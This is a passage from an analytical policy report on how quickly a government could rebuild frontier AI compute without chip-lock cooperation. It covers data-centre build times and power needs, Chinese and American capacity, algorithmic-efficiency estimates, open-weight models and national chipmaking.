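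These businesses show that China has technicians who can handle expensive AI hardware, and that at least some of the work can be done on a production line. They do not show that these technicians could change circuits inside a logic die, where Petrie's security blocks would be. Their skills would be more relevant to locks that manufacturers add to a finished circuit board. To make such locks harder to separate from the chip, O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components, so that each part checks the identity of the others and will not work with a replacement.

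The recovered chips would also be less useful if the government could not repair them when they failed. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones (*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every 27 minutes. Chips that engineers had opened and reassembled would probably fail more often. Without replacements from Nvidia, the government would have to keep some of the recovered chips as spares, which would leave fewer for the cluster.

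## Building and powering a cluster, from Colossus to Inner Mongolia

Recovered chips, like new or smuggled ones, count towards a rebuild only once they have a building, electricity, cooling and a network. In the accounting near the start, P(t) is the number of H100e that a government has the buildings and power to run. The best evidence of how fast P(t) can grow comes from xAI's Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. DeepSeek plans a site in Inner Mongolia, a cold, windy region of northern China, for chips from the Chinese supplier Huawei.

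### Colossus

xAI put its first cluster in an existing factory. It brought about 100,000 H100s online in 122 days, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus of the company that bought xAI in February 2026. This is presumably the four-month build behind Finke's recommended notice period, and it is the same size as the cluster in the Grok 4 example.

The grid could not have supplied Colossus in time, so xAI brought in mobile gas generators. The site began with 8 megawatts of grid power, and the regional utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), approved 150 megawatts only in November 2024 (Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*). Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports that the cluster started up in September 2024, four months after the first generators arrived.

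Colossus 2, a few miles away, has about eleven times the computing power of that first cluster. The table combines SpaceX's power figure for the first cluster with estimates from Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres and its page *Colossus 2* (2026). IT power is the power for the computing equipment alone, without cooling.

| Date | Site | Compute (H100e) | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 130 MW |
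| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | no estimate |
| February 2025 | Colossus 2, land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 946 MW |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2, projected | 1.8 million | 1,531 MW |

SpaceX says it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days, but by Epoch AI's dates the cluster began operating almost eight months after land clearing started. Both figures can be right if SpaceX counted only the time spent installing chips. Ninety-one days before Epoch AI's October date for the start of operation is 20 July, and *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that the first racks were installed that month. Eight months is therefore the better figure for a government that has to prepare a site first.

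xAI again saved time by buying a building, a warehouse of a million square feet. Within six months it had enough cooling there for 200 megawatts, which took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at their own site, by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' count.

xAI bought a former power station across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply electricity. State regulators let it run gas turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit. By September 2025 it had seven 35-megawatt turbines running, 245 megawatts in total. It rented much of its generating capacity from Solaris, and was using 400 of the roughly 600 megawatts in Solaris's fleet, so a second builder in the same hurry would have found little left to rent.

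xAI also had chips. Nvidia had allocated it enough for the whole project, so it could fill each hall as soon as the hall was ready. After a dispute over locks, a government would probably lack exactly this.

The speed had legal consequences, though small ones. Mississippi regulators sought fines of about $6.1 million because work at three sites had begun before a storm-water permit covered it, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. The civil-rights organisation NAACP is also suing over the turbines. A government could exempt itself from such rules, but a shortage of turbines would still constrain it.

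On 30 November 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had a grid connection, which he said would add almost a gigawatt. The connection is at 500,000 volts, according to IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电*. Skidmore's *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (2026) reports that TVA confirmed the connection but not its capacity or how much power was available immediately. The connection came almost 21 months after xAI bought the warehouse and 13 months after the first cluster started.

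Two more buildings should raise the site to 1.7 gigawatts. Musk expected one by the end of November and the other in December. His dates need checking, because in January 2026 he claimed a gigawatt at Colossus 2 when satellite images showed cooling for about 350 megawatts (ServerNews). In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still put the site at 946 megawatts, second to the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

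### The steps and their durations

A builder needs a site, a building shell, a source of electricity, transformers to lower the voltage, and cooling. Crews then install the racks, connect them and test the cluster.

| Step | Time | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 100 MW site on empty land | about 2 years | Industry benchmark, SpaceX |
| Mobile generators | about 4 months from first delivery to start-up | Colossus 1 |
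| Whole site powered by converted jet engines | about 24 months | Rystad Energy, an energy research firm |
| Grid connection | 21 months | Colossus 2 |
| Grid connection, 100 MW | about 7 years | Northern Virginia |
| Cooling for 200 MW | under 6 months | Colossus 2 |
| Racks, network and testing | 64 to 91 days per 110,000 chips | Colossus 2 |
| Finished roof to operation | 150 days | Epoch AI's default |

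The jet-engine and Virginia figures come from Soha's *Cái khó ló cái khôn*, a Vietnamese report that takes the Virginia figure from the International Energy Agency. The 150-day figure, which covers interior work, racks and networking, is an assumption Epoch AI uses to date data centres from satellite images.

Most of these steps can run at the same time. Builders can put up the shell, connect the power and install the cooling in parallel while a factory makes the chips. Installation has to wait for all of them, and testing comes last. Roughly, then:

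time to operation = longest of (shell, power, cooling, chip delivery) + installation and testing

The building shell added no time at Colossus 2, so the completion date depended on cooling and turbines. In most of the United States, getting power takes longest. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, so a builder that doesn't order them early can finish everything else and still have to wait for them. A former power station also helps with power, because it may still have its high-voltage lines, as the one in Southaven does.

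Later halls take less time. SpaceX needed 91 days for the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 and 64 days for the next 110,000, which were also a newer model.

Weaker chips take longer to install because a cluster needs more of them to reach the same computing power. A cluster of 100,000 H100e needs about 40,000 Blackwells or 200,000 Ascend 950DTs. At xAI's pace, installing the Blackwells would take 3 to 5 weeks and installing the Ascends would take 4 to 5.5 months. More crews could shorten this. If the chips arrived gradually, the government would install most of them while it waited for the rest.

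### What weaker chips cost in electricity

Dividing a site's IT power by its computing power gives the power needed per H100e. This was 1.3 kilowatts at Colossus 1 and is 0.85 kilowatts at Colossus 2, which uses Blackwells.

Epoch AI tracks two large Ascend sites in Inner Mongolia, in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The first site uses 910Cs and has an estimated 123,000 H100e on 221 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per H100e. The second mixes 910Bs and 910Cs and has 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. These ratios are weaker evidence than the American ones, because Epoch AI calculates the compute at these sites partly from an assumed chip efficiency.

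A whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The table uses that factor throughout.

| Chips | IT power per H100e | Facility power for 100,000 H100e | Facility power for 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.3 kW | 170 MW | 1.7 GW |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 0.85 kW | 110 MW | 1.1 GW |
| Ascend 910C | 1.8 kW | 230 MW | 2.3 GW |
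| Ascend 910B and 910C | 2.1 kW | 270 MW | 2.7 GW |

A 910C cluster therefore needs about twice as much power as a Blackwell cluster of the same speed. For 100,000 H100e, the difference is about 120 megawatts, or 1.1 terawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost $65 million a year. That is about 2% of the $3 billion or more that the same amount of smuggled Blackwell compute would cost, so it would matter little to a government that needed the chips.

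The extra power matters more for the schedule. Doubling the power requires roughly twice the generators, transformers and cooling. A million H100e would need an additional 1.2 gigawatts, which is about what all of Colossus 2 draws and one and a half times the average demand of the city of San Diego, which Epoch AI puts at 800 megawatts.

### DeepSeek's site in Inner Mongolia

DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs to run its models and would put them in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the plan cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At 0.505 H100e each, 160,000 chips equal about 81,000 H100e, four-fifths as many as in the Grok 4 example.

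The 160,000 chips would use only part of the capacity DeepSeek plans for the region, which totals about a gigawatt across its own campus in the city of Ulanqab and rented halls nearby (ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии*). There appears to be no public power figure for the 950DT. If it needs as much power per H100e as the older Ascends, the chips would draw 145 to 170 megawatts of IT power, about a sixth of a gigawatt.

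DeepSeek began recruiting data-centre managers for Ulanqab in April 2026 and expects part of the site to open in late 2027 or early 2028 (陳, *中美搶攻AI算力高地！彭博：DeepSeek計畫在內蒙古建一座1GW級AI資料中心*). That schedule, at least 20 months from recruiting to opening, is far slower than xAI's. But Huawei may need more than a year to deliver the chips because advanced memory limits its output (Outlook Business, *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*), in which case DeepSeek would gain little by building faster.

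DeepSeek chose Ulanqab for its cheap power and cold climate, with an average temperature of about 4°C. It has not said publicly how it will power the site, but a neighbouring project gives some idea of the options. The wind-turbine maker Envision opened its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab in August 2026, after building the first 120 megawatts in under a year, and plans to reach 800 megawatts by the end of 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*).

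Envision has 420 megawatts of wind farms for the first two phases, which will draw 240 megawatts. Wind turbines in Ulanqab produce 35% to 40% of their maximum output on average, so the farms should yield 147 to 168 megawatts, or 61% to 70% of the load. This fits Envision's target of more than 60%. The campus has batteries that last four hours, enough for a short lull but not for a calm day, so it still needs the grid for the rest of its power.

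### Time to power in the United States and China

Electricity is the main cause of delay for American builders. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calls power availability the main technological barrier to building AI data centres in the United States. It projects that AI data centres could need more than 130 extra gigawatts worldwide by 2030, while total American generating capacity grows by about 30 gigawatts. Builders who bypass the grid usually generate power from gas on site, but Mitsubishi Power, a large turbine maker, has no free production slots until 2031, according to Soha. This is why xAI and Crusoe have turned to generators made from old aircraft engines.

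Chinese builders face a shorter wait and lower costs. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction at about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States, and says China builds faster. SemiAnalysis, which visited the Galaxy campus in September, put its cost at a fifth of comparable American projects, a much bigger gap but one based on a single campus.

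The fastest American project was still quicker than any Chinese project on record. xAI had 239 megawatts running within eight months of breaking ground, twice what Envision built in just under a year. China's advantage is that an ordinary developer can build at Envision's speed, whereas xAI needed rented turbines, a disused power station and lenient regulators.

### China's surplus power and idle halls

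Many commentators argue that China has so much spare electricity that power cannot hold back its AI, and they are probably right as far as energy goes. Enough 910Cs to equal a million H100s would need 2.3 gigawatts. Supplying that average from wind would take 6 to 7 gigawatts of turbines at Ulanqab's rates of output, and Envision alone has installed more than 100 gigawatts.

To use spare energy, a cluster needs power lines, transformers and cooled halls on site, which take months to build even in China. Construction would still probably keep up with Huawei's chip production. Without foreign memory, Huawei would make 10,000 to 41,000 H100e a month, which would need 18 to 74 megawatts of new IT power a month if they used as much power per H100e as the 910C. Galaxy's schedule implies about 40 megawatts of new capacity a month until the end of 2027. Epoch AI projects that the VNET campus will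 grow to 700 megawatts by the third quarter of 2027, or by about 45 megawatts a month. If both keep to schedule, these two campuses in one city could house everything Huawei made after a cut-off, provided the government took the space from their tenants.

Press reports in 2025 also described many new Chinese AI data centres as largely idle, which would give a government more space immediately. There is no reliable national count. Corvino only assumes that 20% of chips are in use, but one of his reasons is that some chips are waiting for a new cluster to open, which suggests that some buildings are late.

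Developers built some of the idle halls speculatively, far from customers, with too few chips or too weak a network for large training runs. A government could use such a hall to run finished models almost immediately, but it would have to bring in more chips, and often more power and a faster network, to train large models there.

### When buildings and power set the rebuild time

A government would have to wait for whichever arrives more slowly, the chips or the buildings. The table shows how many H100e could be accommodated per month at each of three building speeds.

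| Pace of construction | IT power a month | H100e a month, Ascend 910C | H100e a month, Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envision's first phase | 10 MW | 5,600 | 12,000 |
| Colossus 1, first cluster | 32 MW | 18,000 | 38,000 |
| Colossus 2, to June 2026 | 61 MW | 34,000 | 72,000 |

At the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, smuggling would bring in 40,000 H100e a month, mostly Blackwells by the end. One site growing as fast as Colossus 2 could take all of them, but a site growing at Envision's initial speed could take less than a third and could not keep up with even Huawei's lowest rate. A government can build at several sites at once, but a large training run needs most of its chips together, so a single slow site could delay the run.

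Buildings and power are most likely to determine how long the cluster takes if the government already has chips. Suppose it has 100,000 H100e in storage, or has seized that many, moved them out of their data centre and quickly found a way to unlock them. It would then need about four months if it built as fast as Colossus 1, eight if it matched the first stage of Colossus 2, and two years if it built on empty land at the usual speed. If it had to make the chips instead, at 10,000 a month, they would take ten months. The four- and eight-month builds would be ready before the last chips, so only the two-year build would delay the cluster.

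A government that seizes a locked data centre on its own territory also gets the building, cooling and power connection, and can replace the locked servers with unlocked ones. The new racks may need different pipes and cables, so xAI's two to three months for filling a prepared hall is an optimistic estimate for the swap, and Epoch AI's 150 days is a more cautious one. Weaker chips would also provide less compute for the same power. A hall that ran 100,000 H100e of Blackwells on 85 megawatts could run only about 47,000 H100e of 910Cs.

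This advantage disappears if the halls are abroad or if another country destroys them. Plan A deliberately puts each side's data centres within reach of the other's forces, so a government that broke that agreement might lose both its buildings and its chips.

China might not need to move any chips for the smallest training target. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus already has 123,000 H100e of unlocked 910Cs, and VNET says the campus handles training. If the government took over the campus and could use all the chips together at 40% of their rated speed, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in about 119 days. At 20%, a more cautious assumption because developers have had trouble with Ascends, the run would take about eight months.

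Existing halls are less help to a government that wants to keep up with the frontier. The largest AI data centre has doubled in size every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a campus that matched the largest today would be less than a third the size of the largest a year later, so the government would need new buildings and power as well as new chips.

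## Algorithmic efficiency and the case of DeepSeek

A government short of chips, buildings and power may need less of all three if it waits, because developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data. The falling-requirement example near the start assumed that the computation needed for a given level of AI performance halves each year. Most researchers who have measured the fall think it is faster, but their central estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

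### Training a model and running it

Gains in training efficiency reduce the computation needed to produce a model, while gains in running efficiency reduce the computation needed for each task the finished model performs. A government that already holds a model's weights needs only gains in running efficiency.

A model can be cheaper to train and still cost more to run. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. But it cost more to run because it reasons at length before answering, writing many more tokens (words or word fragments).

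*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the efficiency of running AI models improves about 3.2-fold a year. The estimate is based on falling prices for using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. It accounts for falling hardware prices but covers few models over a short period.

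DeepSeek's V4 models illustrate such gains. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when V4-Pro works with a million tokens of text, it needs only 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the memory for stored results that V3.2 needed. The memory saving is especially useful in China, where HBM is scarce.

### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 21 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. V3's training compute, by the approximation used earlier for GLM-5, compares with GPT-4's as follows:

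- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- GPT-4, by outside estimates: about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- ratio: about 6

A sixfold fall in 21 months works out to about 2.8-fold a year. V3 also did better on most benchmarks, so the efficiency gain at equal performance was larger.

This comparison covers only the final training runs and leaves out the earlier experiments, some of which have to be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good in small runs but fail in big ones. The comparison also leaves out the cost of data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars.

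DeepSeek's figure for V3 also excludes the computation behind other models' outputs. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. It is unclear how much V3's training relied on outputs from other companies' models.

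A government copying a published method could skip many of the failed experiments, but it would still need the data. V3's final training run would take about 23 hours on the 100,000 H100e in the Grok 4 example, but the whole project would take far longer.

### Chinese models of 2026

The table applies the same approximation to leading Chinese models whose developers have published the necessary figures.

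| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 100,000 H100e at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 23 hours |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 2 days |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 18 hours |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 days |

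These figures leave out post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason, follow instructions and use tools, but they are still small compared with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. V4-Pro took three times as much pretraining compute as V3, so DeepSeek has not simply used its efficiency gains to save compute.

Accounts of V4's training hardware differ. Zero Future Tech's *DeepSeek V4*, a newsletter article, says the technical report does not name the pretraining chips, and guesses that they were Nvidia's. BTW Media reports that DeepSeek confirmed using Huawei chips for parts of the training. Both could be right if DeepSeek pretrained on Nvidia chips and did some later training on Huawei chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training V4 models on a Huawei SuperPOD, so at least that stage is possible on Chinese hardware.

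### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The threefold estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months. They measured only pretraining and judged models by how well they predicted two standard collections of text.

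Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

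That result depends heavily on 12 Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall, and Llama 3.1 alone a twentyfold fall. Across the three families, results range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a benchmark index from the firm Artificial Analysis, he measured the yearly fall in the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgment was nearly 60-fold. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

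Scher gets higher figures partly because he measures catch-up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to match a capability level that another has already reached. A latecomer knows the goal is possible, can copy methods and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models where they could, to isolate the effect of training compute. Scher also includes gains from post-training, which the threefold estimate omits.

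His method is sensitive to unusual models. The yearly fall was only twofold at one level of the index and about 30,000-fold at another. Critics suggested that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, which used a lot of compute for their performance. Removing both models lowered the figure of 60 to 44 and left the median at 16. Critics also noted that newer models may be better tuned to benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to running the model. The main critic still predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year for one score on the index.

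Other estimates mostly fall between these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's article gives a guess of tenfold for all stages of training, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

The gain from new methods may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gain in efficiency came from two changes: a new architecture, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger runs. Epoch AI notes that the modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, but that estimates for frontier-scale runs require a huge extrapolation.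 If the pattern holds, a government with a small cluster would gain less from new methods than frontier developers do.

Catch-up is the right measure for a government trying to reach a past level of performance. For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that the compute needed falls sixfold to twentyfold a year, with threefold as a cautious case. The sixtyfold estimate depends too much on a few steep trends.

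### Effect on rebuild time

The table applies the main rates to a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. The waiting times assume that a government starts with no chips, adds 10,000 H100e a month and wants to finish the run in 146 days. The requirement keeps falling while the government collects chips.

| Fall in compute needed per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Rebuild if the chips are lost today | Lost in one year | Lost in two years |
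|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 3-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 months | 2.6 months | 1 month |
| 6-fold | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 months | 1.4 months | 8 days |
| 16-fold | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 4 months | 17 days | 1 day |
| 60-fold | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 3.3 months | 5 days | 2 hours |

If the break happened today, the disputed rates of efficiency improvement would change the replacement time by less than three months, because the government would have enough chips before even the fastest rates had much effect. For a break in two years, the estimates range from a month at the slowest rate to a few hours at the fastest. The shortest times are unrealistic because they assume that a rate measured over about two years will continue and that the government can adopt every improvement immediately.

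Efficiency gains make the biggest difference to countries with a poor supply of chips. At 1,000 H100e a month, collecting 100,000 would take more than eight years. If the number required fell threefold each year, the wait would be 18 months, and if it fell sixfold each year, the wait would be 13 months.

These calculations start from the compute xAI used to train Grok 4, which is probably far more than its performance required. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out a month later and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. In Scher's data, Grok 4 reached a score of 65 in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached the same score that September with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1% of Grok 4's compute. Based on that estimate, about 760 H100e could match the score with a 146-day training run.

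The true gap is probably smaller. xAI spent heavily on post-training, DeepSeek may have learned from other models' outputs, and two models with the same score can differ in ways the benchmarks don't measure. Still, 100,000 H100e better describes the hardware needed to repeat that particular run than the minimum needed to match Grok 4.

A government in a dispute might also improve algorithmic efficiency more slowly than these rates suggest. It could still read published research, but foreign companies could stop it from using their models to generate training data. Scher notes that Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI's access to Claude.

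Falling compute requirements also weaken any lock that applies only above a set cluster size. *The Closing Window* warns that governments would have to keep lowering their compute thresholds, and that governing AI through compute would probably fail altogether if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

### Why parity does not get easier

The countries and companies that still have locked chips can use better algorithms too. Suppose they have a million H100e and the government has 100,000. If both adopt methods three times as efficient, they can do what three million H100e could do before and the government can do what 300,000 could, so the government is still behind by a factor of ten. The number of chips the government needs for parity therefore still rises fourfold each year, as described earlier.

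*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from larger investment and 3 times from better algorithms, for a total of about 11 times. A government with a fixed stock of chips would get only the gain from algorithms, so it would fall behind by a factor of nearly four each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year on their performance scale, and that better methods add about 0.3 units a year if training compute stays fixed. At these rates, a government that started level with the frontier and kept the same cluster would fall about five and a half months further behind each year. Because the 0.3 figure is uncertain, the yearly loss could be anywhere from one to ten months.

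CSIS argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for one laboratory to compete, not parity in total compute. It expects China to look for algorithms that make American chip controls matter less. Such algorithms would help China catch up only while its rivals couldn't copy them. But they would shorten a rebuild aimed at a fixed capability, such as help with designing a particular weapon, even if everybody had them.

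### Open-weight models

A government may be able to get close to the frontier without training a model, because DeepSeek has published V4's weights. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by about three to six months, based on its results on reasoning tests. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agentic work, where a model carries out tasks using software tools, V4-Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5. It did less well against closed models on tests of general knowledge.

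This is a developer's judgment of its own model, based largely on benchmarks, and the frontier has moved since the release. The lag could be longer for difficult practical work. But if it is close to six months, downloading a model is much quicker than repeating an old training run, which would take up to 15 months in the earlier example. Training would make sense mainly if the government needed something open models lacked.

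A government can't count on this lag staying short. Developers could stop publishing weights, or an agreement on locks could forbid them to. Developers of open models also need chips for their next models, so locks that slowed them down would eventually leave the government with older models, though it would still have any weights it had already saved.

### Running a model the government already holds

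For a government with weights that work on unlocked chips, the delay lasts only until it has enough chips to run them. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports a test on one server with four of AMD's older MI250 cards. It ran one copy of V4-Flash and handled 64 requests at once, writing 1,327 tokens a second in total, or about 21 for each request. Blablová and Rahman list the closely related MI250X at 383 TFLOP/s. Then:

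- speed of the server: 4 × 383 = 1,532 TFLOP/s, or 1.55 H100e
- copies on 100,000 H100e: 100,000 ÷ 1.55 ≈ 65,000
- requests at once: 65,000 × 64 ≈ 4.1 million

This overstates the H100's advantage, because writing text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and an MI250X has almost as much as an H100. If four MI250Xs count as nearly four H100s, the same cluster could run about 26,000 copies and handle 1.7 million requests. Better software for newer chips could raise either figure. Both cover only writing text, and processing long prompts would take more capacity.

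V4-Pro is larger than V4-Flash. At 16 H100s per copy, as in the earlier trillion-weight example, 100,000 H100s would hold 6,250 copies. V4-Pro uses 3.8 times as many active parameters per token as V4-Flash, so by rough scaling the same chips could handle 440,000 to 1.1 million requests at once. Nvidia says that its 72-chip GB200 unit can generate more than 150 tokens a second for each V4-Pro user, but one cannot tell from that figure how many users the unit can serve at that speed.

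A team of 1,000 weapons designers, each constantly running ten requests, would need about 900 to 2,300 H100e to run V4-Pro. If the government obtained 10,000 H100e a month, it would have enough in three to seven days, so withholding signatures would barely delay such a project.

The delay matters more for uses on a national scale. Corvino estimates that running models in China already took 237,000 H100e around the clock in early 2026, more than twice the size of this cluster. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia would add about 81,000 H100e for its models alone. If running efficiency improved 3.2-fold a year, the work Corvino counted would need about 74,000 H100e a year later, but demand also tends to rise as models become cheaper to use.

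A delay of months would also set a government back further if AI models were doing much of the research on better models. In Tadepalli's analysis, the number of chips available for running models determines how much automated research a developer can do, and gains in running efficiency have the same effect as adding researchers. Progress becomes self-accelerating in 49% of his simulations, although he warns against reading that as a probability. A government waiting for chips would miss some of this research while the keyholders continued it, and it could catch up on their methods only if the keyholders published them or the government stole them.

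## Which governments could rebuild frontier compute

A government that can't buy, smuggle or requisition enough unlocked chips has to make them. It needs a chip design, a factory for advanced logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a plant for advanced packaging (joining the dies and memory), and enough electricity and money to run the finished cluster. No country has all five at frontier scale, though several come close.

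The table rates what each country has on its own soil, whoever owns the plants. "Partly" means a small scale, an older technology or a plant that is not yet open.

| Country | Chip design | Advanced logic | HBM | Advanced packaging | Power and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, at 4 nm | No | Partly | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes, at 7 nm | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
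| South Korea | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Japan | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Netherlands | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| France | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| India | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Russia | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Iran | No | No | No | No | No |

### The United States

The main purpose of locks may be to constrain the American government, because most frontier chips are on its territory. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that the United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. They expect the largest American technology companies to spend $670 billion on clusters in 2026. American firms, led by Nvidia, also design most of the world's AI chips, but the country is much weaker in the last stages of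 manufacturing.

TSMC's first Arizona factory has made chips in volume on N4, a 4 nm process, since late 2024 (IBTimes UK, *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*, 2026). In July 2026, the factory produced its first dies for Nvidia's GB300, a current Blackwell product (Saleem, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, 2026).

Apple's orders give a rough idea of the factory's capacity. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, reports that the factory will have made more than 100 million Apple chips by the end of 2026. If each chip measures about 100 mm², a wafer holds around 640 of them, so Apple alone will have used at least 156,000 wafers in two years, or 6,500 a month.

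A Blackwell has two logic dies, each close to the largest printable size. A wafer holds about 60 of them, and if 60% work, it yields 36. Then:

- 100,000 H100e: 40,000 Blackwells, or 80,000 dies ÷ 36 ≈ 2,200 wafers
- 830,000 H100e, the gigawatt-scale cluster used earlier: 332,000 Blackwells, or 664,000 dies ÷ 36 ≈ 18,400 wafers

Making the logic dies for the smaller cluster would take about ten days of Apple's share of the factory's capacity, and those for the larger one would take less than three months. Logic dies would therefore not delay an American rebuild for long if TSMC kept the factory running.

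TSMC is installing machines in its second Arizona factory, which will use a 3 nm process, and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027 (UDN, *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*). The third factory should receive its first machines in September 2027 (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). If it also needs nine to 12 months from then to reach volume production, it will start in mid-2028 or soon after. TSMC broke ground on the site's fifth phase on 4 December 2026.

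Intel also makes advanced processors in Arizona, using its own 18A process. But a chip designed for TSMC's process would need extensive changes before Intel could make it, and those would probably take a year or more. Intel's factories are therefore more useful to a government that starts the redesign before a dispute.

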